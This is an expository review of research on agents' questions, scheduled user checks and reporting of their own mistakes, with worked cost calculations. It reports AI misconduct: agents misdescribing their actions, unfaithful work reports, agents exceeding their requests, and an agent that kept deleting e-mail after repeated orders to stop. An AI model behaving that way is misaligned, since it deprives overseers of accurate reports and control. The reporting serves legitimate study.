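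Suppose the judge gives the question "Which of these two address columns is current?" 18 for readability and 9 for value. That question costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. The question "Which time zone does the server use?" is just as readable, but the agent could look up the answer, so the judge gives it 1 for value. That question costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units.

This value is not the value of information, because none of the judge's four conditions is about how much harm a wrong guess would do. A question about the delivery notes could therefore score as well as one about the addresses.

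Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 80 pairs of messages for each rating. The judge agreed with the annotators 90% of the time, both on which message was more readable and on which question was more worth asking. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on readability and 87.5% on which question was more worth asking. The choice of judge matters, though, because a different model, Grok 4.6, agreed with the annotators only 77% of the time on which question was more worth asking.

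Two other annotators read 120 pairs of complete conversations and chose the more tiring one in each. In half the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so counting questions couldn't separate them. When the annotators had a preference, they picked the higher-cost conversation 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from the extra cost assigned to needless questions. Reading effort alone did little better than chance, at 57%, but the paired conversations differed so little in reading effort that the study could easily have missed an effect.

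These results support the ranking of conversations more than the size of the cost. The researchers chose equal-count pairs with clearly different costs, which makes agreement easier, and the annotators were reading other people's conversations rather than being interrupted while writing a budget themselves. A unit of attention cost also has no known conversion to minutes or dollars, so it can't replace the c in the earlier formulas.

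### What budgets saved

The main tests covered eight models and 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. The results below are averages on scales from 0 to 100. For the two methods with a question budget, the averages include caps of one, two and three questions.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
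| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Budget | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget with memory and review | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

Agents that never asked questions earned about 35 points, and unlimited questions added 14. Budgets of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of that gain. They kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, which includes the 35 points earned without asking.

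The questions that agents asked beyond a three-question budget added 1.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention, about half the average for all questions. The budget is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

The best limit on questions also depends on the agent. With no limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of cost, while none of the other six models gained more than 3.3. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, whereas Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of cost deducted three points, the agents that gained the most per unit did best with two or three questions, and most of the others did best with one.

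Budgets helped less when the agent had more to find out. In a separate test, agents had to answer difficult research questions while the user held back between 2 and 20 clues. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

The last method in the table adds a check before each optional question. The model rereads its own notes and a record of everything the user has said, then approves, rewrites or blocks the question. The check removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates and slightly lowered the reward at equal cost.

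Even with the record, the check in the shopping tasks mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences, so an agent that could see which waist sizes were in stock decided it didn't need to ask for the shopper's size. Agents without any limit learned only 31% of what the shoppers wanted, so the bigger problem in these tasks was too few useful questions. The judge can't detect missing questions, because it rates only the ones that agents ask. Zhang and colleagues then required the model to give a solid reason for each block, which raised the reward by 5.2 points in a follow-up with three models.

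### Why the gate saved nothing

The value-of-information gate in the table did worse on all three measures than having no limit. It took slightly more attention, earned less reward, and produced questions the judge rated less valuable. Zhang and colleagues based the gate on Dong and colleagues' method but changed the part that accounts for stakes.

Their gate lists up to five interpretations of what the user wants and estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely one. It approves a question if the expected rise is more than about 0.27. For the address columns, a reliable answer would raise that probability from 0.7 to 1, a rise of 0.3, so the gate would approve the question. Because the gate is in effect another rule about confidence, it would also approve a question about the delivery notes, where the rise is the same but the answer is worth only 0.3 minutes.

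The gate was also lenient, and 82% of its best questions exceeded 0.27. That figure was an average of the values the researchers had considered for a unit of attention, which is a different quantity. The gate let confirmations and suggestions through without checking them. In three of the four kinds of task, it also delivered any question that still failed after the agent had revised it twice.

Leniency doesn't fully explain the gate's poor results. In a later test with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues had the gate check every optional question, enforced its refusals and raised its threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, questions fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per conversation, but the agents earned 4.2 points less than agents with a budget at the same attention cost. When the researchers restored the original threshold and added a budget, the gated agents' questions were still less valuable and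 the agents still earned less. The gate's estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of the questions it approved.

Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test the original method in its original setting. Their gate leaves out utility, so their result is little evidence for or against Howard's definition, but it does cast doubt on the probabilities. A model choosing among 15 diseases has a complete list to work from, whereas a customer who wants to change an order might mean something that isn't among the model's five interpretations. In that case, even a correct formula would give high values to the wrong questions.

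### What simulated users can show

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the customer was another language model, GPT-5.5, which was given a list of preferences and told to reveal them only when asked. This makes comparisons inexpensive, and fair because every method faces the same customers. The researchers also know exactly what the agent failed to find out.

The results depend on how forthcoming the simulated customer is. In a smaller test with Astra and a budget of one question, adding memory and review raised the reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent requested. When customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions, the same additions lowered it by 2.5 points. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic, but budgets reduced the attention cost with both, so that finding is more robust.

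A simulated customer also has nothing else to do, so it answers at once. The manager may leave a question unread until she finishes her budget, and the agent must wait or guess in the meantime. The simulated customer can't lose patience and start ignoring the agent, as people do with alarms that are often false. These tests can therefore show which questions an agent needs to ask, but they are much weaker evidence of how many a busy person will put up with.

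### Questions that are useful only together

Dong and colleagues evaluate one question at a time and assume that the agent will act as soon as it has the answer. Their method can therefore miss questions that are valuable only in combination.

Suppose the agent finds an old customer table that it could delete if the sales team has stopped using it and the accountants have their own copy. Each condition has an independent 60% chance of being true. Deleting the table saves the manager 20 minutes if both are true and loses her 60 if either is false. Leaving it alone neither saves nor loses her time.

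There is a 36% chance that both conditions hold, so the agent should leave the table alone for now. If it learns only that the sales team has stopped using the table, deleting it is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 60 = −12 minutes, so the agent should still leave the table alone. The same is true if it asks only about the accountants. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent that looks only one step ahead asks neither.

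Asking both questions is worthwhile. With probability 0.36, the agent learns that it can delete the table, which is worth 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 minutes on average. Each question takes 2 minutes, and the agent needs the second only if the first answer is yes, so asking takes 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 minutes on average. The manager therefore gains an average of 4 minutes.

The animal game has a milder version of this problem. With 100 equally likely animals, a question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent that looks one step ahead should guess immediately, although seven such questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of only 0.35.

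GPT-4.1 didn't give up in this way. At that cost, it asked more than 11 questions per animal on average, probably because it overestimated the value of its early questions, which would have made up for the short lookahead. The published alpaca game suggests this. It gives a value of 0.26 to asking whether the animal is a mammal, when confidence in the best guess is 5%. With three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), a question can at most triple the chance of a correct guess on average, so this one can't be worth more than 0.10. Such overestimates would do harm when the cost per question is high, as it was in the two conditions where Gemini lost.

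Looking further ahead fixes the problem, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With five yes-or-no questions at each step, the model must compute ten new sets of probabilities to look one question ahead and another 100 to look two ahead.

Putting both questions in one message is often easier. The agent could write, "Can I delete the old customer table, or do sales or the accountants still need it?" If that also takes the manager 2 minutes to answer, she gains 5.2 minutes on average instead of 4, and the agent uses only one question of its budget. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 53% of the agents' optional messages contained more than one question when there was no limit, and the share rose to 64% with a budget of one.

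## When to schedule checks in a long task

Asking the user helps only when the agent knows what it is unsure about. An agent that has booked a hotel for the wrong dates but believes they are right won't ask about them, and it goes on to book flights and taxis for the same dates. The user can catch the error by checking the agent's work, but she needs to know when to check.

*When Should Users Check?*, by Jieyu Zhou and four colleagues, treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. At each check, the agent stops and the user confirms that the work so far is correct. Checking too often wastes the user's time, but if there are too few checks, an early error can spoil all the work that follows. A threshold for a single decision, like LookOut's, can't be used to balance these two risks, because the damage from an error depends on how many steps the agent has built on it.

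### How users deal with an agent's errors

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people each supervise real agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. In four of the five tasks, participants checked the work only at the end.

Most of them went through the same cycle. They confirmed whether the final screen showed what they had wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. Then they corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and waited while it redid that step and the ones after it. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included correction.

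Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

The agent's account of its work was a poor substitute for checking the work itself. The most common error was a mismatch between the actions the agent listed and those it had taken. In one case, it listed clicking the date 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

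### The expected time of a schedule

In the model, a task is a chain of N steps. After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. The agent gets step m right with probability p_m if everything before it was right. Once the agent makes an error, all later work counts as incorrect until the user finds the error.

After each step, the software can continue or ask for a check. It can calculate the probability that every step since the last check is correct. For two steps with success rates of 90% and 80%, that probability is 72%.

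Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(i) be the expected time needed to finish from step i with the best schedule, and let T(i, j) be the expected time if the next check is at j. Then

T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + time to correct step m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)],

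where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. If all the steps are right, the user continues from j. If step m is the first wrong one, she has confirmed everything up to m − 1 and continues from there. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible values of j.

The program works backwards from the end of the task, where V(N) = 0. It can leave out the time spent correcting errors, which is the same for every schedule because the user has to correct each error no matter when she finds it.

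### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, and so does diagnosing or redoing a step. Once the user has confirmed the first three steps, the next choice is whether to check after step 4 or only after step 5.

Start with the time needed once she has confirmed step 4. She has to check step 5, and 15% of the time she must also diagnose it, have it redone and check again:

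V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.53.

If the next check after step 3 comes at step 5, there are three possibilities:

- Both steps are right (72.25%), and she is finished.
- Step 4 is wrong (15%). Diagnosing one step and redoing two takes 3 units, and she is back at step 3.
- Step 4 is right but step 5 is wrong (12.75%). Diagnosing two steps and redoing one takes 3 units, and she is back at step 4.

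So T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53). If checking at step 5 is the best choice, V(3) equals T(3, 5), and both equal 2.39 units.

Checking at step 4 takes 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) = 2.96 units. Checking would take 3.06 units if she repeated every failed check at step 4 instead of moving the next one to step 5. The agent should therefore run both steps before stopping.

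For the whole task, the same method gives these expected times:

| Schedule | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Checks after steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |
| A check after every step | 9.0 units |
| One check at the end | 9.7 units |

The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps have only a 49% chance of both being right. Without it, the agent would often do three more steps on top of an error and then have to redo them. The last three steps have a 65% chance of all being right, and less work depends on them.

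### Where checks should go

The best schedule puts checks closer together where steps are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with success rates of 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the rest. Checks in the best schedule were closest together among the four 75% steps. When all 16 steps were equally reliable, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the success rate was 70% or less, but only one check, at the end, if it was 99%.

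Steps can differ in more than their reliability. *Sherlock* (2025) covers automatic checks in workflows where one step may feed several others. It gives the highest priority to checking the final steps, because they determine the result, followed by the opening steps, because their faults spread furthest, and then the steps that combine the most inputs.

If all steps are alike, even spacing is a natural choice. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) proves that it minimizes the worst-case error in a related task, tracing a failure to the step that caused it. In a test with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the other schedules.

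A simple formula gives the best interval for this case. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, assume that a failed check sends the agent back to the previous check, so nobody has to find the faulty step. If each step fails with probability ε and a check costs as much as c steps, a task of n steps with a check every k steps has an expected cost of

(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k).

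The task has n/k stretches of work, each attempt at a stretch takes k + c units of work, and the last factor is the average number of attempts per stretch. When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε).

With a 1% error rate and a check that takes four steps, the exact optimal interval between checks is about 18 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.25% raises the interval to about 38 steps, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors should go only about twice as long between checks.

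Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic. They estimated beforehand that Astra would get 4.9% of steps wrong. They then counted each check as equal to one, four or 16 steps of work, and correctly predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every four, eight and 16 steps respectively would take the least total work. But the checker was a program that made no mistakes and, unlike a user interrupted while working on a budget, could not lose its place.

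### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. The agent was simulated, so the researchers controlled its speed and errors. Participants did each of three kinds of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The error came at the same point in both versions.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time with the model's checks | Time saved |
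|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 225 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 216 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 265 s | 15.6% |
| All tasks | | | 229 s | 13.54% |

Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the model's checks, and seven preferred to check only at the end. The extra checks increased the total time spent confirming, but each check took 38% less time because there was less to review.

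The time saved depended on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

Every task in these comparisons contained an error. At the success rates in the table, an agent would finish about a third of its runs without an error, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. The average saving over all runs could therefore be smaller than 13.54%, though runs with several errors would raise it.

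The position of the checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations of the same three tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedules with checks placed at random. With random checks at the best frequency, the tasks took only slightly longer than with the model's schedules. When steps are equally reliable, a designer can get most of the model's benefit by choosing the right frequency.

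A larger problem is that the experiment's total time includes the agent's running time, which made up 78% of it, and participants had nothing else to do while the agent ran. The operations manager can work on her budget while an agent redoes a step, so redoing it mainly delays the result. But each check interrupts her, and she has to spend time confirming. If each check in the five-step example counted as 5 units instead of 1, the best schedule would be a single check at the end, which would take 19.0 units, against 19.8 with an extra check after step 2.

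### Users who miss errors

The model assumes that a user who looks at faulty work always sees the fault. In five of the 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which what counted as an error was debatable. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The other three were games of Overcooked, in which participants could see that the result was wrong but missed the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

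Suppose there is a 30% chance of an error since the last check, and the manager misses one error in eight. She then approves faulty work in 3.75% of checks and sound work in 70%, so about 5% of the work she approves is faulty. The model would treat all approved work as correct, so she would never recheck it for the errors she missed.

People may miss far more of an agent's mistakes when it asks them often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate suggests that many users click through without reading, but it doesn't prove it, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

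A test by Anthropic provides more direct evidence. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify asking users less often, so it had an interest in the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

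If the manager caught only 13.6% of errors, her approval would lower the chance of a fault from 30% to 27%. Inspecting finished work is different from judging a command in advance, and she might well do better at it. But the drop over a session suggests that checks may become less effective as a scheduler adds more of them in response to unreliable steps. The model assumes that every check works perfectly.

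### Errors that stay local, and errors that do harm

The model also assumes that an error ruins every later step, but a wrong figure in one row of a spreadsheet needn't affect the next row. In two of the invoice trials, participants downloaded the file and fixed it themselves. When errors don't affect later steps, the agent has little to redo after a late check, so there is less reason to check early. The same is true if the agent notices and repairs some of its own errors between checks.

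Redoing a step doesn't always work either. The equation accounts for this by giving the repeated step the same chance of failure as the first attempt, but a correction can also confuse an agent. In the web tasks of *When Users Change Their Mind*, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models from 2025 or earlier, succeeded about 55% of the time within 30 actions after the user added a requirement. Some of the failures must have happened because the tasks were hard, and newer models may do better.

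More seriously, the model counts only time. A check after a step can't prevent harm already done, and redoing the step that deleted the orders table wouldn't bring back the missing hour. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some users stop an agent before it has made any mistake, particularly when a mistake would be impossible to undo.

The check has to come before such steps. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a table is still in use, that deleting it wrongly would lose the manager 120 minutes, and that asking her takes 5. If she always answers correctly, asking prevents an average loss of 6 minutes, so it is just worthwhile, however reliable the rest of the task is. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

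Irreversible actions could be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include about four. Claude itself made these judgements, without seeing how each agent's actions fitted together.

### How often agents stop and users step in

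Data from deployed agents show few scheduled checks of this kind. Anthropic grouped the reasons Claude Code stopped to consult its users in late 2025 and early 2026. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering diagnostic information such as test results (21%). Another 11% were requests for approval before an action. Confirming that finished steps were correct wasn't among the common reasons listed.

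Users interrupted Claude Code more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns for newer users to about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the work Claude Code does in response to one message. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving actions in advance, which works only while they are watching.

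Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, at least on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often than the agent asked for clarification. They interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while the agent asked in about 3%.

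The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that Claude Code asks through a special tool, so they may miss questions in its ordinary replies. The developers they studied are early adopters of one logging program, and about 16% of the sessions come from that program's own repository.

Users interrupted the agent much less often than they complained afterwards. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 46% of prompts, although this figure is approximate because a language model did the classification. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so most of these users were in effect checking after every short stretch of work. A manager who leaves an agent alone until 15:00 doesn't make such frequent checks.

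Coding agents have since begun to stop less often. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place, the default for most individual and team users. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to an interruption. These classifiers check whether the next action is dangerous, so they may well approve a harmless action that takes the task further in the wrong direction.

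Users do seem to attend to plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions but 14.7% of their last actions before a user interrupted. A designer who can include only one check besides the final one could reasonably put it at the point where the agent presents its plan, before it has done work it might have to redo.

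## Applying the models to an agent's own mistake

An agent may find a mistake of its own during the long stretch after the user approves its plan and before she checks its results. It can fix the mistake silently, fix it and mention it in the final report, fix it and alert her immediately, or pause and ask her before fixing anything.

No published model seems to compare all four options. The comparison below is a new derivation that combines published models of alerts and of the value of information. Its numbers are only illustrations.

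### Existing work on telling users about mistakes

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) come closest in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 moments at which an agent had just made an error in a simulated environment, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored each moment and had 12 models continue from it. In the tests with a simulated customer, a recovery counted as complete only if the agent told the customer about the error, before or after repairing it. The agent didn't have to ask permission, because the repair only restored the customer's own settings and asking took an extra turn.

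This is a fixed rule rather than a calculation. It rejects silent repair whatever the stakes, and it treats an agent that tells the customer at once the same as one that waits.

Few models met even this standard. In the telephone and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan, and none of the other 11 models did so in more than 6%. When GPT-6.1-sol was given a plan to explain the error and ask first, its complete recoveries took a median of 15 agent calls, compared with 11 without a plan. The difference is a rough measure of the extra work of asking, but the simulated customer always replied immediately. The operations manager might take an hour to reply, and that delay could easily matter more than the extra calls.

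Whether a model admits a failure can also depend on chance in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers taught the model to open with "Thanks for the question" only when the prompt contained a certain marker, and 19 of 20 versions still followed that rule perfectly at the end of training. The puzzles involved no user who could lose anything, but the contrast suggests that developers who want agents to report mistakes should specify a rule for when to do so.

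Models of escalation, in which an agent hands a decision to a person or a stronger model, do include costs. The confidence threshold in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has the same form as the one for asking the manager about her address columns. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* allows for mistakes by the helper. If the helper is right 95% of the time instead of always, the threshold drops by five percentage points. *When to Intervene?* (2026) applies after a detector has flagged an error and compares the chance that the agent will recover without help with the delay and cost of letting it run. In these models, there is nothing to escalate once the agent has corrected its error.

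In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) modelled how a robot's response to its own failure affects people's trust. They had people supervise simulated hospital robots and fitted the model to 16 participants' choices. After a failed delivery, a person's high trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied having made a mistake, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation, 0.74 if it gave a long one, and 0.67 if it apologised and made a promise. Only the long explanation had an appreciable chance (0.10) of restoring trust that was already low.

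The estimates come from 16 people and are rough, but they show the danger of making trust the goal. A robot designed to keep trust high would deny its mistakes, and Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) is designed to do the task well instead, and it sometimes lowers trust to do so. When a person trusted it too much, it could deliberately fail to pick up a bottle so that the person would step in before it reached for a wine glass. The comparison of the four options therefore counts losses and leaves out trust.

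### Now, later or never

Suppose the manager has asked an agent to update the company's online catalogue. The agent realises that it has changed some prices it probably shouldn't have, and puts the old ones back. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- q is the probability that there was a mistake at all. The manager may have wanted the new prices.
- s is the probability that the repair fully worked, if there was a mistake.
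- r is the loss per hour while the user relies on something that is still wrong.
- T is the number of hours until she reads the closing report.

A fault remains with probability q(1 − s). If the agent says nothing before the closing report, the expected loss by then is q(1 − s)rT. An alert avoids that loss, provided the manager reads it and can put things right quickly. She would have to read the news later anyway, so only the extra cost of interrupting her now counts against the alert. The agent should alert her at once if

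q(1 − s)rT > extra cost of interrupting her now.

This is the earlier rule for alerts, with the loss rate reduced to allow for the chance that nothing is wrong any more.

Let q be 0.95, r $50, T two hours and the extra cost $5. If the agent has compared every price with a backup, s might be 0.98. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 0.02 × $50 × 2 = $1.90, so the news can wait for the closing report. If the agent had to work out the old prices from past invoices, s might be 0.7. The expected loss is then $28.50, so it should alert her at once. With these figures, the agent should alert her immediately whenever s is below about 0.95.

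Now suppose that an untold manager would take a week to notice a wrong price. Reading about the mistake takes her 10 seconds, which is worth about $0.17 if her time is worth $60 an hour. The expected costs are:

| Option | s = 0.98 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | $159.60 | $2,394.00 |
| Repair and closing report | $2.07 | $28.67 |
| Repair and alert at once | $5.17 | $5.17 |

At s = 0.98, a line in the closing report takes the user 10 seconds to read and prevents an expected loss of about $158. Silence would be cheaper only if the chance of a remaining fault were below about one in 50,000. So when a fault could be expensive and the user would be slow to find it, silence is hardly ever the best option, and the agent mainly has to decide whether to tell her now or later.

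The case for waiting is weaker than $1.90 against $5 suggests. If the manager misses the line in the closing report, a remaining fault lasts the whole week. A 2% chance of that raises the expected loss by $3.15, to just over $5. She might miss an alert too, but the agent can still repeat the message in the closing report. The line may also be inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's report can misdescribe what it observed or produced even when the task succeeds.

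The formula also assumes that reversing a correct change does no harm. There is a 5% chance that the manager did want the new prices and the agent has replaced them with wrong ones. If that also loses $50 an hour, it adds 0.05 × $50 × 2 = $5 to the expected loss. The total is then $6.90, and the agent should alert her after all. With this extra term, the left side of the inequality becomes (1 − qs)rT. When q is low, the reversal is quite likely to be a mistake, and the agent would do better to ask before making it.

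The value of s usually comes from the agent's own tests, which can be a poor guide. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software they built in stages. Of the stages that followed a failed one and ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the researchers' hidden tests.

An agent that decides to alert the manager can usually still wait for a better moment. At s = 0.7, the expected loss is $14.25 an hour, so holding the alert for ten minutes while she finishes a page of her budget costs about $2.38. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cost of interrupting her by more than that.

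### Where recorded failures fit

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. They count chatbots as agents. Of the five kinds that arise while the agent is working, the most common was an agent doing more than the user had asked (261 incidents). Another three kinds develop over time, such as an agent carrying permissions granted for one job into another (44 incidents).

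The remaining four concern what happens once something has gone wrong, and they bear on different parts of the inequality:

| Failure | Incidents | What it means for telling the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | The agent has nothing to report |
| Nobody has time to step in | 60 | Some of the loss is over before the user can read an alert |
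| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 42 | Knowing about the mistake may not let the user end the loss |
| Nobody can undo the harm or put it right | 42 | s is close to zero |

An incident can appear in more than one row. Wang and colleagues also recorded each agent's autonomy, meaning how much it did between its user's contributions. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to step in involved high autonomy. One of them was the PocketOS deletion, which took roughly nine seconds, so even an instant alert could not have saved the data.

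Therefore r should include only losses that the user can still prevent once she knows about the mistake, and not completed losses, however severe. At PocketOS the preventable losses were probably large, because staff could at least start rebuilding reservations before more customers arrived.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the counts reflect what people reported, not how often each failure happens. The counts are especially unhelpful for studying silent repairs, because a repair that works gives nobody a reason to report an incident.

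### Pausing before anyone reads the news

An alert has no effect until the manager reads it, and the agent may add to the damage in the meantime. Pausing the affected work prevents that further damage immediately and takes none of her attention.

Suppose the agent has repaired a database table, is 70% sure that the repair worked (s = 0.70), and sends an alert at 11:00 that the manager reads at noon. In that hour, the agent could merge six more columns that depend on the table, each of which would cost $10 to redo if the table is still wrong. With q at 0.95, the expected cost of redoing them is 0.30 × 0.95 × $60 = $17.10. If finishing the job an hour late costs $8, pausing is better by $9.10. At s = 0.98, the expected cost of redoing the columns falls to $1.14, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the agent should carry on. If the agent has other work that doesn't involve the table,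 it can do that first, and pausing the merge costs almost nothing.

Experiments suggest that mistakes grow when agents build on them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. When an agent had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Dokme and colleagues used telephone and banking tasks, in which some models never repaired the original error and kept changing whatever it had affected, for example by buying data for a phone line they had wrongly altered. Two models did this in about a quarter of their runs.

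In another of Dokme and colleagues' environments, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later reversed the correction in 13 of them. An agent that resumes work after a repair should therefore test the repair again before it writes the closing report.

None of these results comes from a test of pausing itself, and a pause can't restore a lost chance to repair an error. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step to find out when repair became impossible. In nine, the erroneous action made repair impossible immediately. In another 14, the agent could still have repaired the error at the end of the run. A pause would not have changed whether repair was possible in these 23 runs, though it might have left less to repair.

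The agent also has to choose a safe place to stop. If it halts while moving the orders table from one database to another, the website may have no orders table. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, advises models planning irreversible actions to prepare for a sudden shutdown, for example by backing up data and recording how to undo what they have done.

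The agent also cannot rely on the user to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an alignment director at Meta saw an agent deleting her e-mail and repeatedly told it to stop. The agent continued, and it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

### Asking before a destructive repair

The examples so far assume that the agent can repair its mistake without losing anything. Suppose instead that at 11:00 the agent scrambles the delivery addresses in the orders table. Restoring the 10:00 backup would fix the addresses but overwrite an hour of staff edits. There is a 30% chance that those edits matter, in which case losing them costs $400. The agent could instead merge the backup with the newer edits, which would fix the addresses and preserve the edits but cost $60 in computing and checking.

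- Restoring the backup costs 0.3 × $400 = $120 on average.
- Merging costs $60.
- If the agent knew whether the edits mattered, it would merge only when they did, at an average cost of 0.3 × $60 = $18.

Without an answer from the manager, the agent should merge. Her answer is worth $60 − $18 = $42.

Asking costs $5 for the interruption, plus $50 for each hour that the addresses stay scrambled. If she replies in 15 minutes, the total is $17.50, so the agent should ask. If she takes an hour, the total is $55, so it should merge at once and report what it did. The break-even wait is about 44 minutes.

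The agent may not know how quickly she will reply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she answers within 15 minutes, and that otherwise she won't see the question until 15:00. Waiting for her answer however long it takes would cost far more than the answer is worth. But the agent can ask, wait 15 minutes and then merge if it has heard nothing. This costs $17.50 either way and has a 60% chance of bringing the $42 benefit, for an average gain of $7.70. A question with a time limit is the counterpart of bounded deferral. If the agent writes "I'll merge the two versions at 11:15 unless you tell me not to bother", she also knows what will happen if she doesn't reply.

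Before asking the user, the agent should see what it can find out itself. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) applies the value of information to this step. In its model, the agent knows that something has gone wrong but not how badly, and it can pay for computing time to measure the damage. If the damage could be one of two sizes, one small enough to be worth repairing and the other too large, measuring it is worth more the further apart the two sizes are.

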